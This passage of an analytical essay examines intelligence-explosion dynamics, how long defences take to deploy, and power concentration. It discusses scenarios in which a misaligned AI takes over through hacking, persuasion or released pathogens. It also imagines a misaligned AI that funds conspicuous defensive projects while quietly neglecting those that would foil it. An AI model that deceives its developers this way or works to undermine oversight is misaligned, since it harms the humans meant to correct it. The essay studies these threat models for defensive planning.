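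The estimate of r depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published figures differ widely. Based on growth in staff and chips, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has been tripling each year. The r values below combine this assumption with the estimates of algorithmic progress they collected.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
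|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and others (2025), initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and others (2025), initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and others (2024), initial training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and others (2025), all stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026), all stages of development | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These estimates cover different stages of development and model sizes, so averaging them would make little sense. Across their range, the same growth in research effort could lead either to a loop that fizzles out or to one that produces a 64-fold gain in about a year.

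### Do experiments need more chips?

The derivation includes only the thinking part of AI research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips for experiments stays the same, most of the researchers might be waiting to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu expressed the dispute in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce experiments with extra thinking, perhaps by designing each test more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and adding researchers raises output only towards a ceiling set by the available compute.

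If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu cite work by Ege Erdil and co-authors, who found it possible that r is above 1, though on mixed and imperfect evidence. If σ is below 1, the requirement is much stronger. Discoveries would have to make further discoveries so much easier that progress accelerated even with a fixed human staff and no help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

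To estimate σ, the researchers looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to a price change by shifting strongly towards the cheaper input, the two inputs are probably substitutes.

The first version of the model counts raw compute and gives σ = 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible. The second counts the number of experiments a company can run close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

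The two versions give different results because the largest models grew so fast. A unit of compute became much cheaper, but a test near the frontier needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, staff accounted for a falling share of research spending. In the first version, companies were therefore replacing people with an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if the two were substitutes. In the second, they were spending a larger share of their budget on an input that was getting more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

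Neither version is clearly right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The second depends on an especially weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond when experiments become scarce.

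Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, later produced an estimate very different from that one third. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it estimated that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of released models. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, leave little room to check for this. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive.

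Improving algorithms does not remove this bottleneck in the second version of the model. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also raises the standard of the frontier models that the experiments have to match. Learning from smaller experiments would help more. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many. If that factor stays fixed, it raises the limit on progress but does not sustain an explosion. An explosion could be sustained if AI researchers became steadily better than humans at drawing conclusions from small experiments, but data from before 2025 cannot show whether they would.

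Compute could also limit progress at the training stage. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and co-authors that many past algorithmic improvements helped most in very large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough compute, so capabilities would eventually stop rising if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Estimates of r from a period of rapidly growing compute might then exaggerate what software could achieve alone.

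### When AI can do only some of the research

The Forethought analyses cover what happens after AI can do everything an AI researcher does. Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance research centre GovAI, asked whether an explosion could begin earlier. In the usual growth model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe for AI research, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

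His alternative divides research into tasks and lets AI progress help through capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Because the tasks complement one another, AI can speed up research only to the extent that it also relieves the humans doing the remaining tasks.

This limit can be calculated from the value of σ that Tadepalli uses, 0.61. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute raises research output no more than about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the maximum is about 370-fold. Greater capability without greater efficiency also fails to produce an explosion, because a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1.

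To estimate the returns to capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled human needs for the software and research tasks that AI completes half the time. This length has been doubling every four to seven months. Tadepalli combined the data with an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length, and estimated returns to capability of 3.45. For the returns to efficiency, the closest equivalent to r, Tadepalli used growth rates from earlier studies and estimated 1.07, just above the threshold.

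The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew many combinations of values from the uncertain inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model behind the 49% figure includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out bottlenecks in compute for experiments and training, which could prevent some of these explosions. It also assumes that past relationships will continue indefinitely, so the figure is not a forecast of what AI companies will experience. The more useful result is that the main uncertainty concerns efficiency. METR's measurements of AI on increasingly long tasks are impressive but mostly concern capability, where returns already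 look high enough.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress had already become self-sustaining, meaning it would accelerate without growth in human staff or chips. They multiplied three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms. Progress is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

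They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and set the returns to research at 1. Epoch's data suggest that doubling effective compute, whether through chips or algorithms, adds about 4.5 points to the score. To produce the next doubling, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by about 15%.

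The available evidence pointed to a smaller gain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made software engineers any faster. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. In an Anthropic survey published in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, employees reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, although it was getting stronger.

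The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as they acknowledge. People judge their own productivity poorly, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. Faster human work also raises total research effort less than it appears to, because human labour is only one input. But 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

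The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improved tenfold a year, as in Ho's 2026 estimate, and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% and a gain of 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders do not know how large that share was at the start or how much the extra effort achieved.

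More direct evidence of AI doing AI research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Favaro and Clark also reported that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, because AI can write a lot of code that contributes little. In tests by AI companies, models generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

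Expert forecasts depend on which event the question describes. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help. Even if he is right, an explosion might not follow, because such an AI could still face low returns or a shortage of chips.

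An acceleration might also stop soon after it started, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model requires two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and further progress has to come from the other. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A spurt could still give one company a large temporary advantage.

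### Why this form of takeoff is hardest for d/acc

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by how much of the process of making AI is improved by AI itself. In a software explosion, AI improves only the algorithms. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also produce the chips, which draws in factories, energy and much of the rest of the economy. They think the two broader types might begin more gradually but could become very fast, and could happen even if a software explosion never did. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries.

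That difference matters a great deal for defensive accelerationism, because a full-stack explosion would involve construction sites, power lines and supply chains that people outside the leading company could see, tax, copy or block. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Such opposition cannot stop a company from rewriting the software in existing data centres.

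A software explosion could also be well under way before the company behind it released a product that showed it. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding a hundredfold, and the public learned of this from an announcement when a new model came out. There are no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research, and outside estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain.

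Faster progress may be a poor sign that an intelligence explosion has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the self-improvement feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder, giving a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. Improvements build on one another when the number is above 1. But a system can cross that threshold before anyone sees acceleration, and progress can be rapid without crossing it. Defenders who wait for a visible speed-up could therefore start late, and treating every fast year as an explosion would raise many false alarms. Internal figures would help most, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

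Software would probably improve faster than physical defences. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter for the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in programming, games and mathematics. They expect slower progress in messier areas. A vaccine trial has to wait for human bodies to respond, and a builder has to install an air filter in each building, however fast the AI that designed it.

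Hacking fits this description best of Buterin's three routes to a takeover, because a computer can test immediately whether an attack on a piece of software works. Formal verification allows equally quick checks, but defenders would benefit from it only if they had the same AI, which they might not during an explosion inside one company. Persuasion is harder to practise in a closed loop, and engineered plagues require laboratory work, so if the acceleration stayed narrow, it would strengthen those two threats less and give defenders more time against them. But Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover a way of learning from very few examples, which could quickly broaden the progress.

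A software explosion also weakens Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, which relied on the second-strongest AI fitting buildings with defenses while the strongest covered fields with factories. In a software-only explosion, the leader can pull far ahead before anyone has built those factories. The second-strongest AI would then have to defend against an opponent that might be several generations ahead, with roughly today's industrial capacity.

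However, the leader would face the same physical limits. An AI that exists only in data centres still depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, and if it killed everyone before it had robots to replace them, it would probably destroy itself too. So defenders might have time to act even after a very fast software explosion. In *AI 2027* this period lasts from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2030, by which time almost all the AI capable of building the defences is working for the attacker.

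## How much time defence needs

In *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the software explosion and the attack. Whether defenders could use that time depends on deployment lag, the time between a defence becoming possible and coming into wide use. Somebody has to notice the threat, design a defence, produce it and get people to adopt it. AI can shorten some of these stages far more than others.

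### Software patches

Software ought to be the easiest case, because copying a patch costs almost nothing. Yet Verizon's annual study of data breaches, summarized in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), found that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully after detecting it, up from 32 a year earlier. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as ones attackers already use, down from 38%. Verizon attributes this to the growing number of flaws. Its data end in October 2025, before AI made that number grow much faster.

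In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public for fear of misuse, to look for flaws in important software. Within a month they had found more than ten thousand serious ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concludes that the limit on progress in security is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

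The backlog was still large in November. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects by 2 November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Some of the gap may come from fixes that maintainers released without a public notice. Released patches still have to reach the computers that need them.

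Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. So AI can speed up designing patches as well as finding flaws, if someone with authority over the code has time to check the result. Much of the remaining delay comes from a shortage of such people and from users who install updates late.

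### Vaccines, ventilation and secure chips

The design stage for vaccines was already short in 2020. The genetic sequence of the Covid virus became public on 11 January, and by 23 January the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, had started its first three programmes, according to Gavi's *A leap forward in vaccine technology*. The first authorization came 326 days after the sequence was published, and other vaccines that CEPI (2022) evaluated took up to 706 days. If an AI had eliminated the first twelve days, the 326-day wait would have been less than 4% shorter. During that wait, the world recorded 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths, which Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* describes as likely underestimates.

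Getting the vaccine to people took about as long again. By late 2021, roughly 22 months after the sequence became public, 52.2% of the world's population had received at least one dose, according to *COVID-19 in Low- and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*. The share had risen to 64.6% by the end of March 2022, but *Evolving trend change during the COVID-19 pandemic* puts it at only 14.7% in low-income countries. One reason was supply, which was not sufficient for an effective rollout in the World Health Organization's African region until early 2022, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage*.

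CEPI wants to have a vaccine ready 100 days after a new pandemic threat is identified. The target in *The 100 Days Mission* covers initial authorization and readiness for manufacturing at scale, so it leaves out most of the adoption stage. Buterin has imagined a faster, automatic process that turns a newly discovered pathogen into instructions for adjusting a person's immune system, with local machines making whatever the instructions require. This would shorten both design and production, but regulators and patients would have to accept a treatment that nobody had tested for long.

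Better ventilation needs no scientific breakthrough, so nearly all of the delay comes from production and installation. If owners upgraded a building's filtration only when they replaced its ventilation system, and did that every twenty years, 5% of buildings would change each year and reaching 90% would take eighteen years. Portable filters and germicidal lamps would avoid most of the building work, and their spread would depend on factory output and on who paid for them.

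Secure hardware has to go through the most stages. Buterin wants manufacturers of critical chips to plan production so that others can later verify what they made, and he cites IRIS, a current project on verifiable hardware, as a starting point. Manufacturers would have to change their production lines, and users would then have to replace their machines. As a historical comparison, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, writes in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that about twenty years passed between personal computers becoming invaluable for most jobs and people using them in most jobs. A secure chip could spread faster if manufacturers put it into devices that people were going to buy anyway, but equipment in power stations and factories may stay in service for decades.

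### What partial adoption does to an 18-fold cut

By Buterin's figures, cleaner air would cut disease transmission fourfold, fast detection and quarantine threefold, and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Together they would cut it 18-fold, but only if everyone had all three. That is just enough to contain measles, which has a reproduction number of 12 to 18.

Suppose that a measure which cuts transmission by a factor k reaches only a share c of the people or places involved, scattered at random. It then multiplies transmission by

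1 − c(1 − 1/k)

At half adoption, cleaner air would leave 62.5% of transmission in place, compared with 25% at full adoption. The table applies the same formula to all three measures and multiplies the results.

| Adoption of each measure | Cut in transmission | New infections per measles case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.67 to 1.0 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 1.6 to 2.5 |
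| 50% | 2.9-fold | 4.2 to 6.3 |

Even at the lower end of its range of infectiousness, measles would start spreading again if adoption fell below about 92%. At the upper end, any shortfall from full adoption would let it spread. A 2.9-fold cut in transmission would still be valuable, because it would contain a disease whose sufferers each infect two other people.

Better technology can only partly make up for low adoption. Even if an AI perfected the filter, the test and the immune booster, so that each blocked transmission completely wherever people used it, half adoption would leave 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one eighth, of the original transmission. That reduction is too small to stop measles, so the world would remain exposed.

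Real adoption is also uneven. *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* reports that by July 2023, 75% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated against Covid, compared with 27% in low-income countries. If the same shares of people adopted Buterin's measures, transmission would fall about sixfold in high-income countries but only 1.7-fold in low-income ones. A highly contagious virus could then keep spreading in poorer countries and repeatedly re-enter richer ones.

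Even a reproduction number below one does not protect the people whom an attacker infects directly. If it is 0.67, each of those people leads to about three cases, including their own. A release that infects a thousand people would then cause a contained outbreak of about three thousand cases, but a release across a dozen large cities, as in *AI 2027*, could still infect a great many. Quarantine could not prevent the first infections, though cleaner air would help if the release happened indoors.

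### The adaptation buffer

When the danger is human misuse of AI, defenders may get some warning. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this warning period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It runs from a capability's first appearance in the leading models until the capability is widely available. During this time, defenders know what terrorists or criminals will soon be able to do with AI, but most of those people cannot do it yet.

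The buffer exists because the leading models are expensive and their makers usually keep them private, but it is temporary because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. Toner wrote that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She therefore thought that trying indefinitely to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would become more and more intrusive and still fail. Governments could instead use the buffer to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

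She suggested lengthening it with modest restrictions, which can delay the spread of a capability, and better forecasts, which can let defenders begin before it arrives. By her account, the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in early 2025.

Anthropic restricted the use of Mythos Preview on the same logic, because it expected other companies to have similar models soon. The results show how much of a buffer can be used up before defenders finish. A two-year buffer would be long enough for many software patches and would just cover the 22 months it took to get a first Covid vaccine dose to half the world. It would be too short to replace ventilation or chips on ordinary schedules.

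Toner warned that the buffer might be too short if AI advanced very fast, particularly if several threats arrived at once. She also said that her argument did not cover AI takeover. That exclusion matters for d/acc because a terrorist has to wait for a dangerous capability to become cheap, whereas a misaligned AI at the frontier has it from the start. If the developer has not announced the system, outside defenders may learn what it can do only after it has begun to act. Defenders have no buffer against such an AI unless someone forecast the capability and prepared before the system existed.

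### Superhuman AI before widespread AI

Buterin expects fast AI progress to speed up the installation of defences too. Alexander gives reasons to expect the inventions to come before the installation. He estimates two intervals, both starting when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The diffusion gap lasts until AI actually does half of those jobs, and the superhuman gap lasts until AI is clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields.

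| | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman gap | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Diffusion gap | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |

He concludes that in most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading. He estimates that diffusion will take ten years, half as long as it took for personal computers, because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than early computer companies' revenue did. Regulation could slow diffusion. AI could speed it up by doing the work of an IT department, so that a company could sign a contract one day and have the AI start integrating itinto the company's systems the next.

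If the two gaps were independent, Alexander's percentages would put the chance that superhuman AI comes first between 44% and 81%, so comparing the medians does not settle the order. The gaps are probably related, though, because he expects diffusion to be fastest when a superintelligent AI organizes it, which requires superintelligence to have already arrived. This makes his conclusion more plausible, although the percentages are still one person's judgement.

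His diffusion gap is also based on jobs, which are only a rough guide to how quickly defences could be deployed. Governments could put filters in hospitals and secure the computers that run power grids long before AI did half of all office work. But a defence that relies on everyone having a trustworthy personal AI would face much the same obstacles as any other AI product.

Alexander also estimates the time until a point of no return, after which humanity could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate it. His median is again ten years, with a 25% chance of less than three. He notes that slow diffusion might delay an attacking AI too, since it may need control over much of the economy. A superhumanly persuasive AI might not have to wait, because it could talk people out of stopping it.

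### Does a warning get defences built?

Even a long interval helps only if people use it. Yudkowsky made this objection in a comment on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, though he said he had not yet read the essay itself. He was responding to a broader hope that if AI develops continuously, defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that some chatbot users develop), and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and he thought large investments in defence before a disaster were even less likely.

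The psychosis example shows that a foreseeable, visible harm can appear without a ready defence. But few people would have paid for one in advance, and the harm fell mostly on individual users. Companies have a more direct interest in securing their own software, and they responded faster when AI began finding large numbers of flaws in 2026. IBM and Red Hat launched a project to help open-source maintainers in May, and Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* counts at least five such initiatives within two months. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up patching.

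This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's generalization. Anthropic also started its search before models of that strength were widely available, so not all of the effort came after a disaster. But most of the coalitions formed only after maintainers were already struggling. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Repairing software also takes much longer than announcing a programme; the 5,087 reports had led to only 629 patches.

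Cyber-defence is close to the best case for a quick response, since the buyer gets much of the benefit. Someone who pays to clean the air in a school or railway station mostly protects other people, so governments would probably have to fund much of that work. Yudkowsky's point about Covid is relevant to whether they would do it before an attack.

### Whether six months is too much

Kokotajlo thought that even a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence would probably lose if it were six months behind, because the more capable AI might think of an attack the defenders had missed or find a way to undermine their preparations. He would have been more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, even during an intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy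 to set that company back by more than three months.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because both the rollout of broad physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would involve delays of several years. If the attacker has to build factories and robots before it can win, a defender who starts half a year later may still finish first.

A simple inequality shows what this requires. Let A be the time the attacker needs to prepare, D the time the defenders need to build their defences, and L the defenders' lag in starting. The defences are ready in time if

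L + D < A

Suppose the attacker needs 30 months, about as long as in *AI 2027*, and the defenders need 20. A six-month lag then leaves the defenders four months to spare, as Davidson's reply suggests. Now suppose AI and robots make all construction five times faster for both sides. The attacker then needs six months and the defenders need four, so with the same lag the attack comes just as the defenders are starting work. Physical delays that slow both sides equally can therefore fail to protect the defenders if the delays shrink while the lag stays the same.

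In practice, these limits would hold defenders back more than the attacker. The attacker in *AI 2027* needs only enough virus for a dozen releases, while defenders have to protect more than 90% of the world's people and buildings to stop something as contagious as measles. The attacker can also wait until it is ready. Its factories look like ordinary economic growth, and the governments in the scenario help to build them. Defenders have to persuade people to spend money on a danger that many do not believe in.

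Some attacks need very little construction. A superhuman hacker can act through computers that already exist, and a superhuman persuader can act through ordinary conversation. Either could delay the physical defences, by disabling the factories that make filters or by convincing officials that filters are unnecessary. Davidson's argument is strongest when the AI wants to replace humanity and survive afterwards, because it then needs power stations, repairs and new chips without human help. The argument is much weaker when the AI only needs to gain control of the people who supply those things.

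Defenders have an advantage over an AI that does not exist yet because they can start first. In the inequality, L is negative for any defence that people begin to install before the attacker begins to prepare. This is possible for air filters, quarantine plans and better patching, but not for defences that themselves depend on very advanced AI. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a version of *AI 2027* in which his plan works, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the personal analyzers meant to resist persuasion. In the scenario, nobody can build them until 2028, when the leading AI might already be working to undermine anyone who tries.

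## Comparable actors and the single decisive leader

Someone other than the leading AI has to build those analyzers, filters and patches, so Buterin's plan needs a multipolar world. To judge whether a world is multipolar, it helps to ask how many actors there are, how close their AI capabilities are, whether each has its own chips and models, and whether each can act without the leader's consent.

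Suppose a thousand companies in fifty countries use AI to guard hospitals, banks and power stations, and all of them rent the same model from one American developer. Only the developer has an AI of its own, so the number of companies makes this world look more decentralized than it is. The customers are equally capable, but the developer may have a better model that it has not released. None of the customers owns the model or the chips it runs on, and the developer can withdraw the service or forbid particular uses. If the model is misaligned and attacks, all thousand companies will be relying on that same model for their defence.

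A hospital group does better if it downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work (its "weights"), and runs it on its own machines. Nobody else can switch that copy off, but it may be much less capable than the leader's newest system, and it improves only when somebody publishes a better one. A country with its own AI laboratory and imported chips is also in between, since it can act freely until the shipments stop.

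Bostrom calls the opposite of a multipolar world a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government. Countries could create a singleton by treaty without any of them being ahead, or an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could impose one. An actor has this, by Bostrom's definition, if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a phrase Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

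A large lead may fall well short of a decisive one. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own.

### Military superiority

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop "superweapons", such as devastating cyberattacks, new kinds of drone, and missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. A later defence of the idea, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), puts more weight on how quickly such a state could invent and field new weapons than on any particular one, since a rival that found an answer to one weapon would soon face another.

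Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give three reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. Capabilities might advance without a sudden jump, so that no country gets far ahead. China might steal the leading American model; Wildeford and Delaney think it very likely could under current security. And nuclear-armed states could probably protect their arsenals well enough to strike back after a surprise attack.

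The threat of nuclear retaliation makes a decisive lead very hard to achieve. If a country has 300 warheads and its attacker destroys, disables or intercepts 99% of them, three still arrive. The attacker would also have to be confident of its success rate in advance, without a realistic test.

Nuclear deterrence protects people less well against a misaligned AI than against a foreign government. A threat of retaliation works only if the victim can identify the attacker, and Wildeford and Delaney note that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods or attack through a swarm with no clear operator. The threat of losing any one city might also do little to deter an AI with copies in many countries. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and Buterin classes these weapons as favouring offence. If the balance of power depends on them, d/acc's own technologies are not maintaining it.

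### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson argues that a country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so their relative sizes stay constant if their growth rates are equal. Once AI and robots can do all the work people do, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, although Davidson notes that most economists expect no great acceleration.

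He models this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant that all countries share. If one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world trades as a single bloc, the country's share reaches 99% when its own output has grown about 200-fold. The rest of the world's output has only tripled by then.

Because other countries can trade with one another, the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so if every country gained the same technology at once, the others could together outgrow it. Davidson thinks a leader could plausibly pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Eight times 25% would exceed 100%, but multiplying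 the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson gives an example in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of world output stays the same, so a leader with more than half could still outgrow the others. It might avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

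Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an obstacle. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself, for example by taking apart a foreign robot or training their own AI models on the output of a rival's. The leader would also want foreign help, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in Germany on how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany.

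Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies competing for foreign customers would work against that effort. Davidson thinks the effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies that extended existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome that fear, and that a single country could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

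An economic lead would be temporary if every country eventually reached the same technological limits. But the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

Davidson also considers whether one company could do all this. He supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To exceed that, the company's factories and robots would have to double every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI reaches human level, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the technology available after a software explosion makes the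 faster rate more plausible than he had first thought, but he still considers this outcome unlikely.

Filters, secure software and fact-checking would not stop a country from pulling ahead through faster growth. The part of d/acc relevant to this route is its aim of spreading technology widely, because copying by others is what mainly holds the leader back.

### Absorbing or suppressing rivals

Kokotajlo expects power to have consolidated by 2028, before defenders can act on Buterin's advice. He describes a possibility in which the first superintelligences are misaligned and use their lead to keep rivals from emerging. They might arrange a merger through political manoeuvring, or offer products so good that competitors go out of business. The American companies also merge in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which is not the scenario's worst outcome.

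A company could also entrench a temporary lead by buying most of the world's AI chips. Davidson suggests it might afford them by attracting more investment with impressive demonstrations, or by using better algorithms to earn more from each chip than anyone else could. It could then lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors through cyberattacks.

Governments can block mergers and break up monopolies, but slowly. The US government sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020, and it took nearly four years, until August 2024, for a judge to rule that Google had broken the law. *AI 2027* allows nine months for the whole takeoff. Regulators could act faster if they set limits in advance on who may own large quantities of chips, though a company whose AI gives officials excellent advice might persuade them not to. Foreign rivals are harder to absorb. Even if every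 American laboratory merged, the Chinese ones would remain, and the Chinese government would have strong reasons to keep them independent.

A leader might also leave its rivals in place and quietly neglect the technologies that could stop it. Kokotajlo imagined a misaligned AI that funds conspicuous d/acc projects but leaves out, or does badly, those that would foil its plans. People disagree about which projects matter most, so the gaps would not prove anything. Davidson suggested that a company's staff could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence of misalignment and could train against it. Davidson doubted that the company would take the trouble, and Kokotajlo expected its leaders to trust the AI anyway. An independent AI of similar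 ability could probably spot omissions that human experts would miss, but absorbing the rivals would remove that comparison too.

### Taking over a state

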